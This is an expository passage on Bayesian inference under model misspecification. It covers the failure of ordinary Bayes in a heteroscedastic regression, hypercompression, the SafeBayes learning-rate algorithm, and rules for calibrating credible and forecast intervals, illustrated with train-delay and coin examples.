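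Ordinary Bayes did very well on all three measures in the control experiment and badly on all three when half of the points were easy. Averaged over the first 100 observations, its squared error was about three times the best available value of 1/40. It favored models with far too many covariates, and its errors were larger than its posterior predicted. More data can make its performance worse for a while. In *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen ran a similar experiment with wave-shaped functions as covariates and found that the squared error of ordinary Bayes increased with the sample size.

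Enlarging the set of models from 50 to 100 covariates made practically no difference in the control experiment. In the main experiment, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered with either 50 or 100 covariates, but it needed far more data with 100. Ordinary Bayes also failed with a single model that always included all 50 covariates, so choosing between models of different sizes does not cause the problem.

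### How bad models can combine into good forecasts

These results seem to contradict a theorem that Andrew Barron published in 1998. Let p̄ᵢ be the posterior predictive for observation i, based on the observations before it. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,\bar p_i)-\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_{\theta^*})\Big)\right]\le \text{a small term},$$

whether or not the model is true. In other words, the system's forecasts are on average almost as close to the truth as those of the best candidate, or closer. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, and the prior must put enough probability near θ*.

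The reason is easiest to see with a finite list of candidates. The probability density the system gives a whole dataset is the prior-weighted average of the candidates' densities, so it is at least the best candidate's prior weight, π(θ*), times that candidate's density. Taking logarithms shows that the system's total log-loss (the sum of the negative log-densities of its forecasts) exceeds the best candidate's by at most log(1/π(θ*)). For the coin this is log 2, or 0.69, even after a million tosses. The system can still become falsely certain about the coin within this bound, because always forecasting 0.4 and always forecasting 0.6 give the same log-loss on average.

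With continuous parameters, the total excess grows like (k/2) log n, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains θ*. In the regression k is 6, so the excess after 100 observations is about 14, apart from a constant, or only about 0.14 per observation. The formula for the expected negative log-likelihood implies that a candidate with nearly the best log-loss must also have nearly the best squared error, so it is hard to see how the squared error could be three times too large.

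This link holds only for individual candidates, but the system's forecast is a mixture of many. A mixture of bell curves with different centres is usually not a bell curve. Such a mixture can be closer to the truth than every candidate in the model, which makes some terms in Barron's sum negative. The bound can therefore hold even if the posterior is spread over candidates that are all much worse than θ*.

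Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad when some mixture of the candidates is closer to the truth than the best single candidate, and benign when no mixture is. Misspecification is always benign if the model contains all mixtures of its members, which is why allowing every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 helps with the coin. Continuous regression coefficients do not give the model all these mixtures, because the mixtures combine forecasts, not regression lines.

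Bad misspecification makes this failure possible but not inevitable. If the train's delays are normal with a standard deviation of 2 minutes and the model assumes 1, a suitable mixture of the model's narrow bell curves reproduces the real distribution exactly. By this definition the misspecification is bad, yet the posterior still settles on the correct mean, because a posterior over a single parameter soon becomes too narrow to produce such a mixture. (If the real standard deviation is less than 1, the misspecification is benign, since mixing can only make a forecast wider.)

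In the regression, the posterior stays spread out for longer. With dozens of coefficients and few informative observations, a candidate can fit much of the noise. Its residuals are then small, so a candidate with wrong coefficients can also have a low noise variance. Such candidates predict different outcomes when the covariates are far from zero, but nearly the same outcome at the easy points, where the covariates are zero. Their average forecast is therefore narrow at the easy points and wider elsewhere. The real noise also has this pattern, which no single candidate can represent.

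This forecast does very well at the easy points, where the outcome lies at its centre and halving its standard deviation lowers the log-loss by 0.69. At the other points it is centred in the wrong place and does worse than the best candidate, but it loses less there than it gains at the easy points. If this explanation is right, the problem should disappear when the models cannot make their noise variance small. In the longer technical report of the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fixed the variance at a value well above 1/40, and ordinary Bayes then performed well.

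They call this hypercompression, because log-loss also measures how many bits a code needs to store the data. A code based on the system's forecasts compresses the data more than a code based on the best candidate, by an amount that would be practically impossible if the model were true. Suppose that candidate θ produced the data. The ratio of the system's density for the whole dataset to θ's density then has an average of at most 1. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 has a probability of at most e⁻ᴷ of reaching eᴷ, so the system has at most that chance of beating θ by K or more units of log-loss.

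In one run of the main experiment, ordinary Bayes led the best candidate by more than 30 units after about 90 observations. Under the model, the probability of such a large lead is below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. Such unusually good forecasts were therefore strong evidence that the model was wrong. The lead lasted until about 100 observations, when the posterior's behaviour changed abruptly and its typical members became almost as good as the mixture.

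Whether ordinary Bayes failed in this experiment therefore depends on what the user wanted. A user who needed forecasts with low log-loss, for example to compress data, would have had no reason to change the method, but it would have done badly for anyone who used the average forecast as a point prediction or relied on the system's estimate of its own squared error.

### How general the failure is

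Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their example is "evilly chosen", but the failure does not depend on every detail of it. The failure persists on a smaller scale if the easy points vary slightly instead of being exactly zero. It also occurs with polynomial covariates and with most of the other priors they tried. One standard prior worked well when half the points were easy but failed when the share was somewhat higher. Common non-Bayesian ways of choosing the number of covariates also had severe problems with the same data, so the trouble is not limited to Bayes' rule.

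The experiments cannot prove the "inconsistency" in the paper's title. A statistical method is inconsistent if it fails to find the right answer even with unlimited data, but ordinary Bayes eventually finds it with 50 or 100 covariates. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen explain that this recovery follows from a general theorem that applies to any finite number of covariates. Because recovery takes longer with more covariates, they suspect that it would never happen with infinitely many. They prove that a condition of the theorem fails in that case, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the question remains open.

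*Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) gives a proof for a different problem, a classification task with infinitely many candidates in which the posterior never recovers. It always puts most of its probability on some bad candidate, though not always the same one. Grünwald and van Ommen describe that example as much more artificial than their regression, but the evidence for the regression comes from simulations of limited size.

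De Heide found that ordinary Bayes also fits too much noise in two real datasets, daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution measurements in London. A posterior with a smaller learning rate predicted substantially better. The noise in both datasets seems to vary with the inputs, as it does in the simulation. Grünwald and van Ommen call this work preliminary, and two datasets are too few to show how common the problem is.

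## How does safe-Bayes choose a learning rate, and what does it repair?

In the regression with many easy points, ordinary Bayes spread its posterior over bad candidates whose averaged forecast happened to be good. In *The Safe Bayesian* (2012), Peter Grünwald proposed giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule and using how predictable the data are to decide how much less. His algorithm, SafeBayes, repairs most of the damage in that regression. But it is designed to find the best candidate, and it can leave a credible interval as overconfident as before.

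### A slower version of Bayes' rule

The remedy puts an exponent η, the learning rate, on the likelihood:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\eta}}{\int \pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,d\theta}$$

This is the generalised posterior. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and at a rate of 0 the posterior equals the prior. At a rate of 1/4, four observations count as much as one does in ordinary Bayes, so this rate would exactly undo a clerical error that entered every train delay four times. After 24 days with an average delay of one minute, the train system's posterior has mean 0.86 and standard deviation 0.38 at a rate of 1/4, compared with 0.96 and 0.2 under ordinary Bayes.

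In a regression, lowering the learning rate η also moves the centre of the posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen show that, with the usual normal priors, the posterior mean of the coefficients is the same as under ordinary Bayes with the prior variance multiplied by η. A small η therefore shrinks the coefficients more strongly towards their prior mean of zero, which limits how much they can fit noise.

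### When slower learning amounts to having a true model

How low the rate must be depends on a requirement called the central condition. It holds at rate η if, for every candidate θ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(Y)}{p_{\theta^*}(Y)}\right)^{\eta}\right]\le 1.$$

If the condition holds at one rate, it also holds at every lower rate. The highest rate that satisfies it is the critical value, η̄. Under the condition, the chance that a worse candidate beats θ* by luck, by a or more units of log-loss, is at most e^(−η̄a). When the model is true, θ* gives the real distribution, so at η = 1 the expectation is the integral of p_θ, which is 1. Grünwald and Mehta (2016) add in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* that a rate of 1 also satisfies the condition when a wrong model contains all mixtures of its members.

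The condition matters because of a construction by Grünwald and van Ommen. For each candidate, define a reweighted density

$$p^{(\eta)}_\theta(y)=p_0(y)\left(\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\theta^*}(y)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Under the central condition, this density integrates to at most 1. If the integral is less than 1, we can assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs, so the reweighted densities form a proper model. At θ = θ*, the ratio is 1 and the density is p₀, so the reweighted model contains the true distribution. Applying ordinary Bayes' rule to this model gives the generalised posterior, because p₀ and p_θ* do not depend on θ and cancel. We would need to know p₀ to write the model down, but we don't need the model to compute the generalised posterior, which uses only the original likelihood.

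This prevents the failure in the regression. No mixture can be closer to the truth than the truth itself, so no term in Barron's sum for the reweighted model can be negative. A small bound on the average of the terms therefore does force the forecasts towards the best candidate.

For the train model, the critical value takes two lines. Let μ be the real mean delay, which is also θ*, and let δ = θ − μ. The log of the density ratio for a delay y is δ(y − μ) − δ²/2. If real delays are normal with variance σ², then

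$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta\delta(Y-\mu)-\eta\delta^2/2}\right]=\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta^2\delta^2\sigma^2}{2}-\frac{\eta\delta^2}{2}\right)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\delta^2}{2}\,(\eta\sigma^2-1)\right).$$

This is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 1/σ². The critical value is 1/4 if the real standard deviation is 2 minutes, and 4 if it is half a minute. In the second case, the system could safely learn faster than with Bayes' rule. For other smooth models with one parameter, the same expansion near θ* gives a critical value of V/J.

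For a fair coin and candidate biases of 0.42 and 0.6, the condition gives a critical learning rate of about 0.11. At that rate, and with equal prior probabilities, the chance that the worse candidate ever gets more than 99% of the posterior is about 1%. Under ordinary Bayes, the chance is 14.8% at 1,000 tosses alone. However, the lower rate also makes evidence for the better candidate build up nine times more slowly. When the candidates are 0.4 and 0.6, which are exactly tied, every positive rate violates the condition. A lower rate then slows the posterior's swings between near certainty in one candidate and near certainty in the other, but does not stop them.

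### How the algorithm picks a rate

The critical value depends on the true distribution, so a user has to choose the rate from data. SafeBayes does this by testing how well each rate would have predicted the observations so far:

1. Set up a grid of rates that starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For one of these rates, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the generalised posterior from the earlier observations only.
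3. Calculate the log-loss of every candidate on the new observation, average these losses with the posterior weights, and add the result to a running total.
4. Repeat this for every rate and choose the one with the lowest total. If several tie, take the largest.

The total for a rate η is

$$S(\eta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_i)\big].$$

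Each term is the expected loss of forecasting with a single candidate drawn from the posterior. A more obvious choice would be the loss of the averaged forecast, −log 𝔼[p_θ(yᵢ)], which averages before taking the logarithm.

The coin shows why the order matters. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The averaged forecast is 0.5, and its log-loss is 0.693 on every toss. Each candidate alone has an expected log-loss of 0.714, and so does a candidate drawn at random. The averaged forecast is better by 0.02 per toss, even though the posterior has not shifted toward a better candidate. The expected loss of a random draw is always a weighted average of the candidates' own expected losses, so it cannot be lower than that of θ*, and it gets close only when the posterior puts little weight on bad candidates. Hypercompression therefore does not improve a learning rate's score under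 safe-Bayes.

The usual Bayesian way to set a constant like η is empirical Bayes, which favours rates that produce hypercompression. It maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability the system gives to the whole dataset after averaging over θ. This is the product of the probabilities forecast for each observation given the earlier ones, so maximising it minimises the total log-loss of the averaged forecasts. In the regression with easy points, hypercompression is strongest at a rate of 1, so empirical Bayes tends to choose rates close to 1.

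Grünwald and van Ommen confirmed this with the single model that always includes all 50 covariates. In that model, choosing η is equivalent to choosing how strongly to penalise large coefficients, which is a common use of empirical Bayes. Empirical Bayes was the best method in the control experiment but did terribly when half the points were easy. Putting a prior on η and averaging over it gave essentially the same results.

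Grünwald and van Ommen also tested an "in-model" variant of SafeBayes, which scores the forecast of the candidate at the posterior mean of the parameters. Since that forecast belongs to the model, it cannot benefit from mixing either. They found that this variant needs less data before it works well, but it has two weaknesses that the version with random draws does not. The posterior mean can be a good candidate even if most of the posterior lies on bad ones around it, and the choice of rate depends on how one writes the parameters, for example as a variance or a standard deviation.

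### Results on the regression data

When half the points were easy, both versions consistently chose learning rates below 1 and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. They needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, as one would expect when half the observations carry very little information. They soon settled on the right number of covariates, and raising the maximum from 50 to 100 hardly affected them. In the control experiment, where the model was right, they did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

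In a variation, the covariates were polynomials of a single input and the true curve was flat at zero. With 100 observations, about half of them easy, ordinary Bayes fitted a curve that followed the noise. SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and stayed close to the flat line.

A calculation with V and J gives a similar number. With the logarithm of the noise variance as the parameter, V is 1/2 and J is 5/4 in these data, so the central condition holds near θ* only for rates up to 0.4. (For the coefficients, the limit is at least 0.5.) The agreement may be partly luck, because SafeBayes does not estimate the critical value directly. Further from θ*, the condition fails at every positive rate, because a candidate with a tiny noise variance gives the easy points an enormous density. Grünwald and van Ommen note that their argument still holds in modified form when the critical value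 is zero.

The lower learning rate makes the posterior wider than a rate of 1 does, but also moves its centre from badly wrong coefficients to nearly correct ones. Most candidates in the region around the new centre predict well, so the posterior concentrates on good candidates despite being wider.

With the single 50-covariate model, the in-model variant had the lower squared error but was underconfident, predicting larger errors than it made. The version with random draws predicted its own error more accurately, but that error rose for a while as data arrived, a milder form of the problem seen with ordinary Bayes.

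With the same model, both versions also predicted better than ordinary Bayes in the control experiment, even though the likelihood was correct. The true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied, and a lower learning rate partly made up for this. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead drew the coefficients from the prior, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as any other method. SafeBayes still usually chose a rate of 1/2 or 1/4, but this did little harm to its predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest treating a chosen rate far below 1 as a warning that the model is wrong. These results make the warning ambiguous, because a poor prior can also trigger it, and SafeBayes can choose a moderately low rate even when the prior and likelihood are both correct.

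### Other models and real data

A better prior does not always make the learning rate unnecessary. The Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours small coefficients, prevents the failure in a regression like the original one. But De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, found that it fails when the covariates are 201 wave-shaped functions, as does the horseshoe, a leading prior for data with many irrelevant covariates. A learning rate of 0.25 gave excellent results on the same data. They found a similar failure in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and a rate of 0.125 substantially reduced the loss.

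The gains were smaller on real data. Compared with the ordinary Bayesian lasso, SafeBayes reduced the mean squared prediction error by 2% for daily maximum temperatures in Seattle (from 6.16 to 6.04) and by 5% for nitrogen dioxide levels in London (from 1,201 to 1,142). SafeBayes also beat the horseshoe on both datasets.

SafeBayes does not always choose a low learning rate when the model is wrong. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) ran it on samples from a 1988 survey of American men's wages. It overwhelmingly chose rates close to 1, even after they removed a relevant variable from the model. With a few coefficients and thousands of observations, the posterior is too narrow for hypercompression, so a lower rate has little to repair.

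### What the theorems guarantee

Grünwald and Mehta prove that the generalised posterior concentrates near the best candidate if the rate is below the critical value. For a candidate θ drawn from the posterior,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2(\theta^*,\theta)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{\bar\eta-\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IC}_{n,\eta}\big].$$

Here d measures how much the reweighted densities of θ and θ* differ. IC, the information complexity, is the average extra loss of posterior draws over θ* on the observed data, plus 1/(ηn) times the divergence of the posterior from the prior. In a regular model with k parameters, IC shrinks roughly like k log n/(ηn), so a smaller η means slower learning. But the factor in front increases with η. It equals 1 when η is half the critical value and grows without limit as η approaches the critical value, so the best rate usually lies somewhat below the critical value.

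The distance d is weak. To get the same kind of bound for the extra log-loss or squared error, Grünwald and Mehta add a "witness" condition. It requires any candidate that is worse on average to do worse with reasonable probability, not only through enormous losses that almost never occur.

De Heide and colleagues prove that some positive rate satisfies the central condition for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, under certain assumptions. The inputs and parameters must be bounded, extreme outcomes must be exponentially rare, and the model must contain the correct average outcome for every input, though it can be badly wrong about the noise. They suspect that the assumption about averages is often unnecessary. The assumption about extremes is harder to drop, because very heavy-tailed outcomes can violate the central condition at every rate.

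All of this assumes the user already has a suitable learning rate. Much less is known about the rate SafeBayes picks. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the theorem in *The Safe Bayesian* requires a fixed upper limit on the ratio between the densities of any two candidates. That ratio has no limit for two bell curves with different centres, so the theorem does not cover the regression in which SafeBayes did so well. The theorem also applies only to the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not to the final posterior that people would normally use. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that trusting the algorithm beyond these conditions takes a "leap of faith", but they expect that a better proof could remove both restrictions.

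Even a full proof of concentration would not establish coverage. The train with a real standard deviation of 2 minutes makes this plain. The rate that would give its interval the proper coverage, 1/4, is also the critical value, so one might expect SafeBayes to find it. In a large sample, however, the expected loss of a random draw exceeds that of θ* by about

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{1}{\eta n}\right).$$

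The first term comes from the error of the posterior mean and is nearly the same at every rate. The second comes from the width of the posterior and is smallest at η = 1, the highest rate on the grid. Given enough days, the version with random draws therefore chooses η = 1 and leaves the coverage at 67%. This is the right choice by its own standard, because the ordinary posterior already settles on the correct mean and a wider one would only add worse candidates. The example also shows that the central condition is sufficient for concentration but not necessary, since the posterior concentrates here even at a rate four times the critical value. Grünwald and van Ommen list valid credible sets around θ* as an open problem.

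### The cost of refitting

SafeBayes needs a separate posterior for every combination of learning rate and observation. With 25 rates, that means 2,500 posteriors for 100 observations and 125,000 for 5,000. This is manageable in linear regression with standard priors, where a formula gives each posterior directly. Most other models need a separate simulation to approximate each posterior.

De Heide and colleagues call the SafeBayes algorithm "computationally very slow" and say that practical use requires a faster version or an alternative. Ray and colleagues repeated most of their simulations 1,000 times, but managed only 100 repetitions for SafeBayes with 5,000 observations, even though their model had just two coefficients. The learning rate SafeBayes chooses also depends on the order of the observations, even when that order is arbitrary. Grünwald and van Ommen got similar performance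 when they chose the rate by leaving out one observation at a time and scoring it with the same losses. This method does not depend on the order, but the existing proofs do not cover it.

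## Can a learning rate make intervals and predictions trustworthy?

Several rules for choosing the learning rate are designed to give intervals their stated coverage, though SafeBayes is not. These rules work well when only one parameter matters, or when the model's uncertainty about every parameter is off by a similar factor. Forecasts are harder to fix because the learning rate hardly affects them in large samples.

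### One parameter

At learning rate η, the posterior's large-sample covariance is V⁻¹/(ηn), while the estimate's actual covariance is V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. With one parameter, the two are equal when η = V/J, which is 1/4 for the train with a real standard deviation of 2 minutes. That rate corrects the train's intervals at every level.

In large samples, SafeBayes keeps the learning rate η at 1 for this train, so coverage stays at 67%. With a flat prior, it keeps η at 1 for every possible dataset, because η then affects its score only through the width of the posterior.

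Syring and Martin proposed a rule in 2019 that targets coverage directly. It uses the bootstrap, treating the observed data as if they were the whole population:

1. Draw many new datasets from the observed data, with replacement.
2. Compute the 95% credible region from each one at the current learning rate.
3. Count how often these regions contain the estimate from the original data, which plays the part of θ*.
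4. Lower the rate if the count is below 95%, raise it if the count is above, and repeat until it settles.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, also in 2019, matched the posterior's information about θ to that of a bootstrap distribution. The resulting learning rate is tr(VJ⁻¹V)/tr(V), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter, it reduces to V/J.

An earlier rule by Holmes and Walker, from 2017, compares how much an observation changes the system's beliefs. It sets η so that the expected change under the real data equals the change that ordinary Bayes would expect if the model were true. For the train model, their formula works out as

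$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{\sigma^2+c}},$$

where c is the prior variance plus the squared distance from the prior mean to θ*. When σ² is 4, this is never below 1/2, so coverage cannot exceed 83%. With a standard normal prior and a true mean of one minute, the rate is 0.71 and coverage is about 76%.

Wu and Martin tested all four methods on this model in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, with 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. Coverage stayed at 95% under the Syring and Martin rule and the Lyddon et al. rule, however wrong the assumed variance was. Under SafeBayes and the Holmes and Walker rule, coverage fell quickly as the error in the assumed variance grew.

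### Two parameters that need opposite corrections

The posterior covariance at any learning rate is a multiple of V⁻¹, so it can equal the sandwich only if J is a multiple of V. Suppose a system estimates the mean delays of two unrelated trains and assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the real variance is 4 for the irregular train and 1/4 for the punctual one. The irregular train needs a learning rate of 1/4 and the punctual one a rate of 4, so no single rate works for both.

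*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) proposes choosing the learning rate whose normal posterior is closest to the normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. One version of the rule sets the rate to k/tr(JV⁻¹), where k is the number of parameters. For the two trains, this gives 0.47, whereas the formula of Lyddon and colleagues gives 2.13. The large-sample coverages below come from the same normal calculation as before. The last column gives the coverage of a joint region, a disc that holds 95% of the posterior for both means.

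| Learning rate | Reason for choosing it | Irregular train | Punctual train | Joint region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary Bayes | 67% | 99.99% | 77% |
| 0.25 | Right for the irregular train | 95% | practically 100% | 99% |
| 4 | Right for the punctual train | 38% | 95% | 42% |
| 2.13 | Lyddon and colleagues | 50% | 99.3% | 57% |
| 0.47 | Onizuka | 85% | practically 100% | 92% |
| 0.38 | Right for the joint region | 89% | practically 100% | 95% |

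Lyddon and colleagues' formula does worse than ordinary Bayes here because it averages the two rates the trains need, 1/4 and 4, so the punctual train dominates. Onizuka's rule averages the variances and inverts the result, which gives the irregular train more influence. Onizuka proves that a closely related version, tr(V)/tr(J), never gives a higher rate than Lyddon and colleagues' formula.

If a user applied Syring and Martin's rule to the joint region, the learning rate would approach 0.38. That rate gives the joint region its intended coverage, but a passenger who looks only at the irregular train still gets an interval with 89% coverage. The user could calibrate each interval separately, but would then have a different posterior for every question.

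Simulated regressions show the same pattern. Wu and Martin's comparison includes one with four coefficients in which the noise is much larger when one covariate is high. In the most extreme setting, the 95% joint regions performed as follows:

| Rule | Average rate, 100 observations | Coverage, 100 observations | Coverage, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 95% |
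| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 69% |

Lyddon and colleagues' average rate fell to 1.25 with 400 observations, which suggests that poor estimates of J in small samples caused part of the shortfall. When the noise had heavy tails but did not depend on the covariates, the other three rules had coverage close to 95%. In a similar regression with uneven noise, Onizuka found coverage of 91% to 94% for the new rules at every sample size, compared with 45% to 79% for Lyddon and colleagues' formula.

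Syring and Martin's rule has the best record on coverage, although no one has proved that it works in general. It is also slow, because it computes a separate posterior for every bootstrap dataset. For a model of how many papers 915 biochemists published, Onizuka's implementation took 26 minutes to choose a rate and fit the model, compared with under two seconds for the formulas.

### Correcting the whole covariance

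A method that changes the shape of the posterior, as well as its size, can serve both trains at once. Müller's approach discards the posterior and uses a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. Jewson describes two alternatives that keep the prior and Bayes' rule but alter the likelihood. Giummolè and colleagues (2019) adjust its curvature. Frazier and colleagues (2023) replace the negative log-likelihood with a quadratic expression in its gradient,

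$$\frac n2\;\bar g(\theta)^{\top}\hat J^{-1}\,\bar g(\theta),$$

where ḡ(θ) is the average gradient of the log-likelihood over the data and Ĵ is an estimate of J. Near the maximum-likelihood estimate, ḡ(θ) is approximately −V(θ − θ̂ₙ). Substituting this gives a normal posterior with inverse covariance nVJ⁻¹V, which is the sandwich covariance once inverted. For the two trains, both intervals then have the right coverage. The method still depends on a good estimate of J.

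Bagged posteriors avoid estimating J. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, credit the method to Bühlmann and to Huggins and Miller. It draws many bootstrap datasets, computes the ordinary posterior from each, and averages the posteriors. The average has two sources of spread, the width of each posterior and the variation between their centres, so its large-sample covariance is

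$$\frac{V^{-1}}{n}+\frac{V^{-1}JV^{-1}}{n}.$$

This variance always exceeds the sandwich variance, so in a large sample coverage of θ* cannot fall below the stated level, but the intervals are wider than they need to be. For the irregular train, the variance is 5/n when it should be 4/n, and coverage is 97%. When the model is right, the variance is twice what it should be, and coverage is 99.4%. Bootstrap datasets of size 2n would halve the variance, which would correct it when the model is right but reduce coverage for the irregular train to 88%.

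Bagging also helps with the fair coin that a system believes must be biased towards heads or tails. Each bootstrap dataset usually produces a posterior probability near 1 for one of the two candidates, but which candidate it is varies between datasets. Averaging these posteriors replaces the false certainty with a more moderate probability for each candidate, close to the share of bootstrap datasets that favour it.

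### When the interval is in the wrong place

These corrections don't move the centre of the posterior, so they don't help if θ* differs from the quantity of interest. In a medical example from Wu and Martin's comparison, doctors want to know the smallest improvement on a diagnostic scale that patients notice as a benefit. An analyst fits a logistic regression to patients' yes-or-no answers and reads the threshold off the fitted curve, but the real curve has a different shape.

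In the worst case, the 95% intervals for the threshold covered the true value in about 73% to 75% of datasets with 100 patients, depending on the rule for choosing η. With 400 patients, coverage fell to between 23% and 29%, because the estimate was typically off by about 0.5 and the intervals extended only about 0.35 on either side of it.

Wu and Martin solved the problem by changing the loss from the logistic likelihood to the share of patients whom a threshold classifies wrongly. The threshold that minimises this loss in the whole population is the one doctors want, whatever the shape of the curve. When Syring and Martin's rule set the learning rate, the new posterior's intervals covered the truth 96% of the time with 400 patients, although they were almost three times as long. SafeBayes set the rate close to 1 for the same posterior, and the intervals covered the truth 62% of the time.

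### Can the data reveal the right rate?

Zafar and Nicholls suggested in 2024 using a posterior predictive check to choose the learning rate η. The check simulates new datasets from the fitted model and tests whether the real data look unusual compared with them. Their rule is to use the smallest η for which the real data's log-likelihood passes the check.

Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this cannot work in ordinary linear regression with normal noise and a flat prior. If the model fixes the noise variance at σ₀², the check's p-value is

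$$P\!\left(\chi^2_n>\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{\sigma_0^2}\right)\quad\text{for every }\eta,$$

where RSS is the sum of squared distances between the data and the fitted line, and χ²ₙ is the sum of n squared standard normal variables. Changing η does not move the fitted line. It does change which parameter value generates each simulated dataset, but the check measures that dataset against the same value, so the difference cancels.

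For 100 days of the irregular train, RSS/σ₀² is around 400 and the p-value is almost zero at every rate, so the rule accepts none. For the punctual train, the ratio is around 25 and every rate passes, so the rule picks the lowest rate on the grid, although the right one is 4.

If the model learns the variance under the standard "reference" prior, the p-value depends on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the data. The rule's choice therefore doesn't depend on the data either, and it is usually the lowest rate on the grid. In simulations with 80 observations, this made 90% forecast intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those of ordinary Bayes, and they contained 97% to 99% of outcomes. Informative priors make the p-value depend on the data again, but Le argues that it then reflects conflict between the prior and the data more than a wrong model. The proof does not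 cover the complex model of changing word meanings for which Zafar and Nicholls reported good results.

Lee and colleagues instead give η a prior and update it according to how well the posterior from the training data predicts separate calibration data. A user who cares about parameters scores the joint forecast of the whole calibration set. As that set grows, this amounts to favouring rates at which the posterior density at θ* is high. A user who cares about forecasts scores each calibration point separately. The method gives a distribution for η, so the final answer can include uncertainty about the rate. It can also handle other settings of the loss at the same time.

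Choosing the learning rate by scoring the joint forecast adapts it to the error in one particular training set, so it does not calibrate intervals as Syring and Martin's rule does. In the train example, with a flat prior and unlimited calibration data, the best-scoring rate puts θ* exactly one posterior standard deviation from the posterior's centre. But that much calibration data would reveal θ* on its own, so the example shows how the criterion works, but shows less clearly when someone would need it.

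### Why the rate hardly changes forecasts

After 100 days of the irregular train, the system's forecast for the next day is a normal distribution with variance 1 + 1/(100η), which is 1.01 at a rate of 1 and 1.04 at a rate of 1/4. Lowering the rate to 1/4 raises the coverage of the interval for θ* from 67% to 95%, but raises that of the forecast interval only from 67% to 68%.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. They compare the posterior predictive at rate η with the "plug-in" forecast, which uses the single estimate θ̂ₙ. The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. For all rates in a fixed range that excludes zero and infinity, this distance is, with high probability, at most

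$$2\max\!\left\{\varepsilon_n+e^{-Cn\eta\varepsilon_n^2/M},\;\nu_n\right\}.$$

Here εₙ describes how closely the posterior concentrates around θ*, νₙ bounds the effect of the error in θ̂ₙ, C is a constant, and M measures how strongly forecasts respond to small changes in θ. The bound shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

The proof compares both forecasts with the forecast at θ*. The plug-in forecast is close to the forecast at θ* because θ̂ₙ is close to θ*. For the posterior predictive, the proof splits the parameter values into those near θ*, which give nearly the same forecast, and those far away, which have almost no posterior probability. The proof requires only that the posterior concentrates and that nearby parameters give similar forecasts, so the model does not have to be true. So if the forecast at θ* is overconfident, the large-sample forecast stays overconfident even with a lower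 learning rate.

A user could avoid the theorem's conclusion by lowering the learning rate fast enough as data arrive. For the irregular train, setting η to 1/(3n) would keep the forecast variance at 4, which is about right. But the system would never learn more about the mean than it could from a third of one day's data, so its interval for θ* would be too wide to be useful. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues show that their result still holds for a falling rate as long as ηn grows without limit, but here ηn stays at 1/3.

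The learning rate can matter more in small samples. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time comes up tails five times in a row, which happens about 1% of the time. The plug-in forecast then gives heads zero probability, and any finite learning rate would do better. In a simulation with yes-or-no data, the choice of rate still made some difference with 100 observations. The theorem is also consistent with the regression with many easy points, where SafeBayes improved predictions because the ordinary posterior had not yet concentrated. It does not cover Bayesian neural networks, which don't meet its assumptions.

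### Widening the forecast itself

Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, put the exponent where it still matters in a large sample. They keep the ordinary posterior and raise the density of the new observation to the power η:

$$f^{(\eta)}(y_{+})\;\propto\;\int p_\theta(y_{+})^{\eta}\;\pi(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

For the train model, this is a normal distribution with variance 1/η + 1/n, so a rate of 1/4 gives almost exactly the right forecast. (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues credit Wu and Martin with a "twice-tempered" forecast that also lowers the rate in the posterior. Wu and Martin list that option but prefer the simpler one, since the posterior's width makes little difference in a large sample.)

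They choose η with a bootstrap, as Syring and Martin do, but count how many of the observed outcomes fall below the forecast's upper limit. With only 100 observations and an assumed variance 40% of the real one, 95.2% of new outcomes fell below the 95% limits.

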